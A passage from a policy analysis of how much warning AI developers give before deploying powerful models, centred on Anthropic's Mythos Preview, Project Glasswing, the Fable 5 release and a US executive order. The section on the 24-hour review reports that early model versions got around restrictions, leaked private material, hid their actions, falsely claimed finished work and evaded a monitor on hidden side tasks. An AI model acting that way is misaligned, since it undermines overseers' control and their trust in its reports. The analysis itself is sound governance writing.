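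Some of the arguments about 2025 also arise from the wording of the commitments. The version that OpenAI and Google signed in July 2023 covers only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". By Google's account, Gemini 2.5 Pro fit that description, while OpenAI could argue that GPT-4.1 did not. The September version covers models more powerful than the company's own best. Under that version, OpenAI could have made much the same argument about GPT-4.1 if it counted o3 as its best model.

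*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* covers newer promises, but judges only what the companies wrote down. Researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, compared twelve frameworks with good practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment), and gave "we will" a higher score than "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

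SaferAI's scores were low, with a median of 18% across all twelve companies. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. SaferAI deliberately set the bar at the level of industries with decades of experience, so these scores are better compared with 54% than with 100%. A company could have scored 54% by adopting the best commitment already in any company's framework on each criterion.

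On sharing information with governments and other companies, the gaps were wider:

- **Anthropic, 90%.** In the version assessed, from May 2025, it would "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than its basic safeguards.
- **G42, 90%.** This company from the United Arab Emirates committed to giving its government "more detailed information" than it gave the public. SaferAI had helped to write its framework.
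- **Amazon, 75%.** It described "threat sharing with other providers and government agencies".
- **OpenAI, 10%.** It mentioned working with governments but did not specify what it would tell them.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. Even Anthropic's sentence, the firmest of these from a leading developer, has no deadline.

OpenAI scored 10% even though Wang and colleagues credited it with sharing information with the government, because the two studies measured different things. OpenAI had an agreement with the government's testers, but its framework did not clearly require it to inform them. The framework also did not commit OpenAI to alert anyone if a model reached Critical, the higher threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI still announced that Astra might have reached Critical, so a low score does not prove that a company will keep quiet. The low score does mean that outsiders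 could not have counted on the announcement.

Developers can also weaken written commitments just when they are needed. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately". In the August version, published the month after Grok 4 came out, xAI changed this to "we may notify".

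## Claude Mythos Preview inside Anthropic: six weeks of use before the announcement

Anthropic's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the announcement, gives both dates. AI companies have no standard procedure for reporting on models that only their own staff use, so outsiders would not normally learn when internal use began.

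Mythos Preview was a larger step up in ability than most new models are. In Anthropic's tests, it could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic limited the April release to selected organisations.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since internal use began |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 February | Anthropic sees signs of strong abilities during training and holds a 24-hour review | |
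| 24 February | Internal use begins; Anthropic publishes a new safety policy and a risk report | 0 |
| 26 March | Draft announcement leaks; Anthropic confirms that the model exists | 30 |
| 2 April | Anthropic rewords its rule on internal models | 37 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model | 42 |

### The leak

The public first heard about the model because Anthropic mistakenly left a draft announcement where anyone could find it, among close to 3,000 unpublished files, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Two outside security researchers found the material. After Fortune, the magazine that ran the story, contacted Anthropic, the company closed off access and blamed "human error" in setting up the software behind its blog.

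In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities". The company expected a wave of similar models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond, so it planned to give defenders early access. In its statement to Fortune, Anthropic confirmed that this was its most capable model so far and that a small group of customers was already testing it.

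Hospital staff who read the story on 26 March learned what kind of danger to expect, but not when anyone else would get the model. The leak is no evidence that Anthropic would warn people voluntarily, because nobody there meant to publish the draft that day. The draft itself is slightly better evidence, because Anthropic had frankly described the danger before anyone outside asked it to. Anthropic repeated much of that message in its announcement 12 days later.

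### What the 24-hour review found and missed

Anthropic had let its staff use new versions of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. The progress it saw while training Mythos Preview worried the company enough that it first limited the model to a small group for 24 hours. During that time, nobody could run it in tools such as Claude Code, where a model carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

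Specialists in security, in alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and in interpretability (what happens inside a model as it works) ran about a dozen sets of tests at once. These included:

- automated conversations that probed for bad behaviour, some of them with the model's awareness of being in a test suppressed
- checks on whether the model could evade safeguards, or was deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities
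- a replay of one week of real requests from staff who use AI for programming
- attempts by security specialists to get the model to steal its own weights or the company's most important cryptographic keys

The team found no evidence that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own. It had refused to help with the thefts, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing hidden side tasks without a monitor noticing, and it sometimes claimed to have done work it had not done. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and the company lifted the block.

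The most worrying behaviour appeared only after that. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions of the model. The model got around restrictions to finish its tasks, made private material public, and in rare cases tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is fairly confident that these were reckless attempts to complete assigned work, with no hidden goal. It adjusted the training and thinks the final version is much better. It also admitted that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first deployed the early versions.

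In section 4.1.4 of the system card, Anthropic explains why the review fell short. The problems tended to occur in long sessions on computers connected to a network, and the automated tests could not imitate such sessions well. The worst behaviour was also rare, so finding it would have taken a very large number of sessions. Keeping the group of testers small made the review safer, but the model was used for fewer kinds of work than it would be normally. The testers also had only a day, so they concentrated on blatant failures. Anthropic still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with a rehearsal on an earlier version.

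Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, conclude that tests before deployment are necessary but can't be the main means of control. They want developers to deploy in stages, monitor models in use, and require periodic reauthorisation. They also point to Anthropic's finding that the model privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests. Test results are less informative if the model can recognise that it is being tested.

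This also limits what a willing company could announce before internal use. On 23 February, Anthropic could have told the public that it had a much stronger model and was checking it for a day, but it could not have described the incidents because it did not expect them. An honest notice would have been vague about the danger, and Anthropic would have had to update it as staff discovered more.

The 24-hour review resembled a very short warning window in that it had a fixed length and Anthropic held the model back until it ended. But the public did not learn about the review until six weeks later.

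### The dispute over the February risk report

On the day internal use began, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and the first risk report under it. The *Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic considered all its models, "including those we run only internally", and calls Claude Opus 4.6 "our most capable model and the one used most internally". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report makes claims only about Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so its conclusions do not apply to Mythos Preview.

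Anthropic must have had a good idea by then that Mythos Preview was stronger, because that was why it had held the special review. Anyone who read the risk report that week to find out what Anthropic was running internally would have gotten an outdated answer. It is less clear whether the company broke its own policy.

Version 3.0 required risk reports to cover all publicly deployed models, as well as any internal model that Anthropic had determined could "pose significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models". Any internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically met this test. If Anthropic made such a determination between reports, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk analysis. A footnote tied these risks to the policy's four capability thresholds: two kinds of chemical and biological weapons production, sabotage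 by AI systems, and automated research.

The fullest case against Anthropic is a post titled *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*. It relies heavily on *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the discussion that Anthropic eventually published on 7 April, which rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models" and described extensive use of the model as an autonomous agent. That sounds like an internal model with additional risks. If Anthropic determined this on 24 February, then by the post's count the discussion was due on 25 March, 13 days before it appeared.

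Anthropic has a plausible defence. A risk that is higher than before but still "very low" may not be "significant", and using a model as an agent in many parts of the company is not clearly the same as large-scale, fully autonomous research. Most importantly, the 30 days began only when Anthropic made its determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one. If Anthropic made its determination on or after 9 March, or never made one, it published in time. Anthropic also probably did not choose the date to keep the model out of the risk report, since it could have done that less conspicuously by starting internal use a day later.

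The post's author asked Claude Opus 4.6 whether the rule covered Mythos Preview. It answered that there was a strong case that it did, but the author was less sure and called the matter "iffy".

The author is more confident about a second alleged breach. Anthropic had to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deployed" a significantly more capable model, with no 30-day allowance. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. These included Microsoft, Google and other companies whose software runs much of the internet. Anthropic had not defined public deployment, and the author argues that any use outside the company should count.

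One commenter objected that the natural meaning is access for ordinary members of the public, who still did not have access on 7 April. Others replied that Anthropic had quoted the rule on more capable models to explain why it was publishing a discussion that day. The commenter's reading seems closer to ordinary English, but it would mean that neither the policy's rules for internal models nor its rules for public models cover a limited release. Anthropic did not officially reply in the comments.

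For a hospital, the risks the policy covers matter more than whether either charge is correct. None of the four thresholds concerns hacking. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, noted that version 3.0 had dropped the earlier policy's references to cyber operations without giving a reason. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking abilities, but acknowledged that the policy had not required it to. Even on the strictest reading of the 30-day rule, Anthropic did not have to tell anyone about those abilities while the model was internal.

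### Later versions of the rule, and Model 2

Anthropic changed the wording on 2 April, five days before the announcement. Under the new wording, it would compare an internal model with the models in a previous risk report instead of with its public models. The company's summary of the update describes two other clarifications and mentions "smaller edits for style and clarity". The change probably made no difference to Mythos Preview, because Opus 4.6 was the strongest model it would be compared with under either wording.

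By July the rule had changed further. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly higher risks than any model it has publicly analysed. For internal models, only risks from misalignment and automated research now count. Risk reports must also discuss whether decisions to deploy such models internally between reports still seem reasonable.

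Under these rules, outsiders get more information, but only afterwards. There is still no deadline for the determination that starts the 30 days. The new version also lets a risk report describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic says that having to include very recent changes at short notice made it difficult to produce thorough reports.

The next risk report shows how these delays work in practice. Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covers the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report disclosed an internal system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the system appeared to be more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic had no plans to release it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk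 Report* quotes Anthropic as calling Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", a later model in the Mythos line, and notes that the company did not describe a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

If Model 2 was in use by the report's cut-off date, the public learned of it at least 30 days after its use began. A warning tied to release would never have covered it, because the model was not released. Anthropic still disclosed it, and the risk reports deserve credit for that. In the spring, GovAI had welcomed the reports' coverage of internal models and found that no other frontier developer published anything similar in a structured way, though it also pointed out that Anthropic was largely assessing its own work.

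### Why internal use can be the first danger

Ordinary products are mostly safety-tested before sale, because the main risk is to the buyer. METR argues that this is a poor model for advanced AI, which can harm outsiders while its developer is still keeping it secret. METR worries that someone could steal the weights, that an employee could misuse the model, perhaps for ideological reasons, or that the model could act on goals nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to other computers. Researchers who work with dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone uses the results, and METR thinks developers of powerful AI should too.

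METR recommends that developers test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Anthropic's review roughly met that standard. METR also thinks the public has a right to know what is coming so that it can prepare. Its example is an image generator that makes perfectly realistic pictures of anything users request. People who know such a system exists can be suspicious of pictures, even if they can't use it.

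Charnock and colleagues make a related case, drawing on 2025 work by Charlotte Stix and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research. One concern is that an internal model may have privileged access to the weights and training systems of its successors. Another is that a few people inside a company could gain a great deal of power from a model that nobody outside knows about. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview in training new models and building safeguards, which gives the first concern some substance. But none of the incidents Anthropic described from those six weeks came close to a catastrophe, so the case for notice before internal use still rests mainly on what stronger models might do.

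The argument is weaker for some dangers. A model that helps novices make biological weapons is a threat mostly when novices can use it, and a few thousand vetted employees with monitored accounts pose a much smaller risk than the general public. For misuse by customers, a warning before release may come early enough.

### What developers could disclose

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish or report information about internal models in four categories:

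| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research ability; how the model differs from public ones; how much of the company's computing internal models use |
| Usage | The kinds of work the model does; how long it runs without human steering; how many changes to training systems a human expert reviews |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; how the company has tried to defeat them; results of tests for misaligned behaviour |
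| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; what the company will do if the model behaves badly |

Information on capabilities would help outsiders notice sudden jumps in what models can do and judge how quickly AI is speeding up AI research. Rivals could also use it to learn about a new model well before its release, or feel pushed to automate their own research faster. Usage details would help outsiders estimate how much harm an accident could do, but they might reveal a company's working methods or embarrass it if staff were checking very little of the model's work. Publishing the safety measures would give outsiders some assurance, though it could also help attackers or a misaligned model get around those measures. Information on governance would let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its own rules.

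Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside reviewers. Some facts could go to regulators first and to the public after a short delay. They suggest that developers disclose test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. California already requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

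The proposal's examples do not include the date when internal use began or will begin. A developer could supply everything in the table and leave outsiders unable to work out how long a model had been running. Reporting the date afterwards would take almost no effort, but announcing it in advance would require a company to hold back a tool that its own researchers want. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had made its staff four times as productive on average. If Anthropic had given 30 days' notice on 24 February and waited, it would have gone without that help until 26 March, the day of the leak.

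### Would early notice help rivals and thieves?

METR concedes that secrecy gives some protection, because thieves are less likely to target a model they don't know exists. Like OpenAI with GPT-2, METR borrows the idea of responsible disclosure from computer security. It asks developers to publish their policies for disclosing dangerous abilities, but does not insist that they announce each ability immediately.

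The objection is strongest against a detailed notice, which could help rivals copy the method behind a model's abilities and help thieves plan around the security protecting its weights. A company could announce that a much stronger model will go into internal use in 30 days without revealing either. Competitors would still learn that such a model is possible, and thieves would learn that there is something new worth stealing. Anthropic could reasonably have worried about both in February, when it believed nobody else had a comparable model.

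For 12 days after the leak, rivals and thieves knew about Mythos Preview while Anthropic was still preparing its announcement. Whether this caused harm remains unsettled, since a rival's decision to hurry or a failed theft might not become public. Anthropic released the model much as it had planned in the draft, with access for defenders first, so the early publicity did not obviously upset its plans.

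Knowing how long other companies use their models internally before announcing them would show whether six weeks is long or short. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that researchers used Codex, its programming agent, to monitor and debug the training of new Codex versions. The statement gives no start date for this use, so there is no interval to compare with Anthropic's 42 days.

A confidential notice would avoid much of the risk from rivals and thieves. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside testers, including government organisations, and used their results in its risk assessment, so some officials knew about the model before the system card was published. Anthropic does not say in its overview of this testing when they got access. Access before 24 February would have given those officials advance notice of the internal deployment, but by March Anthropic's staff were already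 using the model every day.

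## From Mythos Preview to Fable 5: nine weeks between announcement and general release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, after six weeks of internal use, and gave it only to selected organisations. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Software makers had 63 days to find and fix flaws before the public could use a model this strong, but in April they had no way of knowing how long they would have.

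### Five announcements and no date

Anthropic called the limited release Project Glasswing. It gave access to 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026), and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They would use the model to search for flaws in their own products and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

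The company did not plan to make Mythos Preview itself generally available. It hoped to release models of that class eventually, once it had safeguards that could detect and block their most dangerous outputs, and it would test new safeguards first on a less risky model. A reader in April could tell that a similar model would probably be released to the public, but not whether that would happen in the summer or the following year.

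Anthropic returned to the subject four times:

| Date (2026) | Day | What Anthropic did | What it said about general release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Launched Project Glasswing | An "eventual goal" for models of this class |
| 22 May | 45 | Published its first results | "In the near future", once it had far stronger safeguards |
| 28 May | 51 | Released Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model | "In the coming weeks" |
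| 2 June | 56 | Added about 150 organisations to Glasswing | It still had to develop the safeguards |
| 9 June | 63 | Released Fable 5 | Available that day |

The closest thing to a release notice was Anthropic's post of 28 May, which reported "swift progress" on the safeguards. Articles such as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) carried the news well beyond Anthropic's customers. But the post gave the timing only as "the coming weeks", and the release came 12 days later.

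The next post made the release sound further away. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) states that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which the company and, to its knowledge, all other developers had "yet to develop". A week later, Anthropic judged its safeguards good enough. They may have been in their last round of tests on 2 June, and Anthropic may not have counted them as developed until they passed. Even so, a hospital that had read both posts would have had good reason to expect more than a week before the release.

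The expansion brought the programme to roughly 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new partners came from more than 15 countries, and some worked in power, water and healthcare, which the first group had not covered well. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, so they had at most seven days with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out.

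### What the public got on 9 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers it instead. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking safeguards.

Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that would reliably get past the safeguards. They found none in over 1,000 hours. Britain's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule such methods out, so it aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch people using them. It also made the classifiers overcautious, accepting that they would block some harmless requests, so that it could release the model "both safely and quickly".

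If the safeguards hold, Fable 5 gives attackers little new help, and the nine weeks were mainly useful for preparing for models that other companies might release with weaker safeguards. If someone breaks Fable 5's safeguards, any unfixed flaw becomes an immediate problem.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. The report does not show how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

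Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it has published much more detail about those. eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* lists the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the ones for November, which cover several Claude models:

| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
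| Confirmed by reviewers | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Finding possible software flaws had become easy, but people still had to check and fix them. For many of them, a security firm had to reproduce the problem, judge its severity and write a report. Maintainers, who are often volunteers, then took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

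Maintainers had patched 6% of the reported flaws by 22 May and 12% by November. Anthropic thinks it misses some fixes, because maintainers don't always announce them. Still, most of the open-source flaws it had reported must have been unpatched when Fable 5 came out.

The totals may also make the problem look worse than it was. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information on software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months into the project for *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity also found 202 fixes in the ledger, although Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

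Attackers did not obviously benefit in the meantime. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) reported that in the first half of 2026, VulnCheck confirmed attacks using 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. Fable 5 was available for only the last three weeks of that period, so this is weak evidence about what happened after its release.

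For most of the nine weeks, only about 50 organisations had access, though Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need tools this strong. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the policy institute IAPS, described the programme as limited to "a few major technology companies". The only bank among the named partners was American. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that German banks were asking the authorities and security experts about the risks. Smaller firms could benefit indirectly by installing patches their suppliers issued.

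Open-source maintainers could apply for access and received Anthropic's reports, but they lacked time. Anthropic set aside $100 million for using the model, which mostly uncovered more flaws to deal with, and donated $4 million that could help pay people to deal with them.

### Whether Anthropic exaggerated

The head start was worth less if Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic claimed. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and denied that the model was better than others at finding flaws. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who objected that outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves.

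On 11 June 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of the public evidence. The review separates finding a flaw from exploiting it (working out an attack that uses it), both of which an attacker needs to do.

Epoch measured exploitation by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one index, then compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models did equally well on some tests that critics had cited, but several of those tests used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others were so easy that both models scored near the maximum. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, also found a significant improvement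 on simulated attacks with many steps.

The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But they were also searching much harder, with up to $100 million of free AI use available, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. Epoch's best counterexample is curl, heavily audited data-transfer software whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Of Mythos Preview's five reports on curl, one was a minor flaw and four were not vulnerabilities. Epoch thinks the model's advantage in finding flaws was mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws mattered.

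Schneier may well be right that Mythos Preview was not much better at finding flaws. But Anthropic's claim about exploiting them holds up, and exploitation was a large part of the danger.

### When rivals caught up

If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in April, a company that kept pace with the trend would match it around November 2026. Epoch's confidence interval gives a range of July 2026 to May 2027. On 2 June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months.

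At least one rival was probably faster. In early September, OpenAI released Astra, which has Critical hacking ability. The two companies use different tests, so Astra may not have matched Mythos Preview, but its release suggests that Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted at most five months.

Anthropic could therefore have delayed Fable 5 by another month and still been well ahead of Astra. A year's delay would have achieved little unless OpenAI and others had also agreed to wait.

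### How security researchers handle dangerous knowledge

Software security already has a routine for giving people time to prepare, called *coordinated vulnerability disclosure*. It sets fixed deadlines for the kind of private notice that OpenAI took as a model for GPT-2. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovering it or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Anthropic follows this convention for the flaws that Claude finds.

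Maintainers can also send a patch early to companies that distribute the software. These companies accept an *embargo*, a promise to keep the patch secret until an agreed hour, when everyone publishes it together. *TLP Is Not a Suggestion*, by the security company Akamai, points out that the process has no legal force and works only because the participants want it to.

The fixed deadline would be the most useful part for AI companies to copy. Maintainers know how long they have, and they can't put off the work forever because the details will come out anyway. Under Anthropic's policy, maintainers of a program in which Claude found a flaw on 7 April could have until 6 July to fix it, 27 days after Fable 5 was released.

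A dangerous model is harder to handle than a single software flaw. One team can usually patch a flaw, and keeping the flaw secret protects users until the patch is ready. But thousands of organisations have to prepare for a new model, so the notice has to be public, which means attackers will read it too.

### The PHP leak

In October 2026 an embargo failed for two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. OpenAI and the security firm Calif had independently reported the underlying problem on 11 August, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). PHP's developers kept it secret for 70 days, but it became public two days before they planned to publish the patch on 22 October.

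Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) gives the developers' timeline, in Coordinated Universal Time:

- **20 October, about 15:00.** The flaws' reference numbers began to spread online, along with a wrong release time and severity score. There were no technical details.
- **19:30.** The developers published a warning and moved the patch forward by a day.
- **About 20:00.** Calif accidentally posted a video of a working attack. It deleted the video, but copies spread.
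- **21 October, 07:41.** Chainguard, a company that had received the patch under embargo, released it more than six hours early.
- **14:00.** The developers published the patch for everyone.

Nobody involved seems to have wanted to help attackers. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that one of the people who posted the reference numbers was a consultant trying to alert other PHP users. A contact had told the consultant there was no embargo. Chainguard's chief executive defended the early release as a decision made after talking to other researchers.

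An early patch can do harm by revealing the flaw it fixes. Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* explains that attackers compare the patched software with the old version to find the flaw, often within hours. This happened with PHP. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that attacks began within hours and that London's Metropolitan Police was among the organisations that took websites offline. Three weeks later there had been millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, partly because the attack was hard to carry out on a real website. Some experts thought the threat had been exaggerated.

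An announcement that a model will come out in 30 days would reveal much less than the PHP leak did, because it wouldn't point to any particular flaw. The preparations could still help attackers, since each patch issued during the window reveals a flaw that slower users still have, and Mythos Preview was clearly better at turning known flaws into attacks. Attackers who have been stockpiling secret flaws might also use them before somebody fixes them.

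Staying silent about the model would not be safer, since the flaws exist either way. But the window between announcement and release has to be long enough for companies to write patches and for users to install them. For some users, no realistic window would be enough. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reported that 73% of PHP installations were running versions that no longer got official support.

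### A warning or a product launch?

There is a good case that Anthropic gave a warning and acted on it. In April it told the public what Mythos Preview could do, then kept models of that class from general customers for nine weeks and paid for defenders to use one first. It had said that better safeguards must come before general release, and by its own account they did. People outside the programme also took notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the release of Fable 5, describes security staff working since April to prepare for attacks that use AI.

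The nine weeks between announcement and general release can be seen as a staged product launch. Anthropic released Fable 5 when its own safeguards were ready, just as any company finishes a product before selling it. Nothing Anthropic published tied the date to how many flaws people had patched. The early users were also valuable customers, whom Anthropic would charge five times as much as for Opus 4.8 once the free credits ran out, and the publicity was excellent. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that Anthropic went from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

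The second account explains the release date better. If Anthropic had been waiting for defenders, it probably would not have added 150 organisations to the programme a week before releasing Fable 5. But the partners' patches show that the staged launch gave defenders a useful head start, even if Anthropic's reasons for it were commercial.

The four questions have mixed answers. Anthropic told everyone about the danger, but only its partners could use the model to check their own software. The public had no notice of the limited release, because some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for weeks when it was announced. The public had 63 days' notice of the general release counting from that first announcement, or 12 days counting from when Anthropic said "the coming weeks". A US government order soon took Fable 5 offline for a time, but Anthropic had not planned that. The notice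 was specific about the harm, but it gave no date and named a model that Anthropic did not intend to release. Anthropic did wait for safeguards before the release, but it announced no waiting period. A hospital that started a three-month security project on 7 April would have finished it four weeks after Fable 5 came out.

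## The US government's 30-day early access period

One week before Anthropic released Fable 5, President Donald Trump signed an order inviting AI developers to give the government access to their models most capable of hacking up to 30 days before other outsiders. The order specified a number of days for early access, which companies' own safety frameworks generally don't. But the access is for officials, who must keep what they learn confidential.

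### What the order provides

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), was a response to Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing. The order is dated 2 June 2026, and Section 3 gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a secret test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government.

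Under clause (a), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark and set a threshold on it. A model that scores above the threshold is a *covered frontier model*. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

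Because the test is classified, outsiders can't work out for themselves whether a new model is covered. The test also measures only hacking, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even though early notice to a government might matter most in biology.

Clause (b) sets out what developers can do under the voluntary scheme:

- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
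- give the government access to a covered model for "up to 30 days" before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early to protect critical infrastructure

The 30 days therefore end when the limited release begins. News reports, such as CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, often described them as coming before release in general. For Mythos Preview, the government would have had access before the first Glasswing partners, who got it weeks before the public announcement in April. As written, this gives the government earlier notice than the public has had of any model discussed so far.

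"Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer could give the government a model the evening before its partners get it and still comply with the order. The clause also contains no provision that the company wait for the government's results or change its plans if they are alarming.

The government's access is subject to "confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". These requirements make sense because a company won't hand over its most valuable product if officials might leak it, and knowing which government computer holds the model would help thieves. But the order does not require anyone to tell the public that a covered model exists, that officials are testing it, or what they found. Even if the NSA concluded that a model was extremely dangerous, a hospital might first hear of the model on the day of its release.

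Under clause (c), the section does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new AI models. Officials who wanted to stop a release would have to persuade the company or find another legal power.

Hospitals could still benefit without hearing a warning. In the same order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get better security tools, including covered models "where appropriate". The Treasury was to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If officials used their 30 days to find flaws and get them fixed, hospitals would be safer once they installed their usual updates. But the order doesn't make a model's release date depend on progress on any of this.

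### Why 90 days became 30

An earlier draft, which Trump abandoned in May, was also voluntary but gave the government 90 days. Tech Policy Press compared the two texts and found that both ruled out licensing, although some officials had earlier talked publicly about an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines.

AI companies and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, lobbied against the draft as too heavy a burden on business, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. Sacks called the cut to 30 days "a game changer" because developers could now comply without delaying their releases. Participants in the discussions Sacks joined had also agreed that the order would apply only to models with a big jump in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not to every new version of an existing model.

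The pace of releases supports Sacks. OpenAI released Astra no more than 70 days after it previewed its previous major model, GPT-5.6. If a 90-day review of GPT-5.6 had started on the day of the preview, officials would still have been reviewing it when the stronger Astra came out. A company facing such a delay might decline to take part in a voluntary scheme. The review would also delay defenders' use of the new model, unless they had early access.

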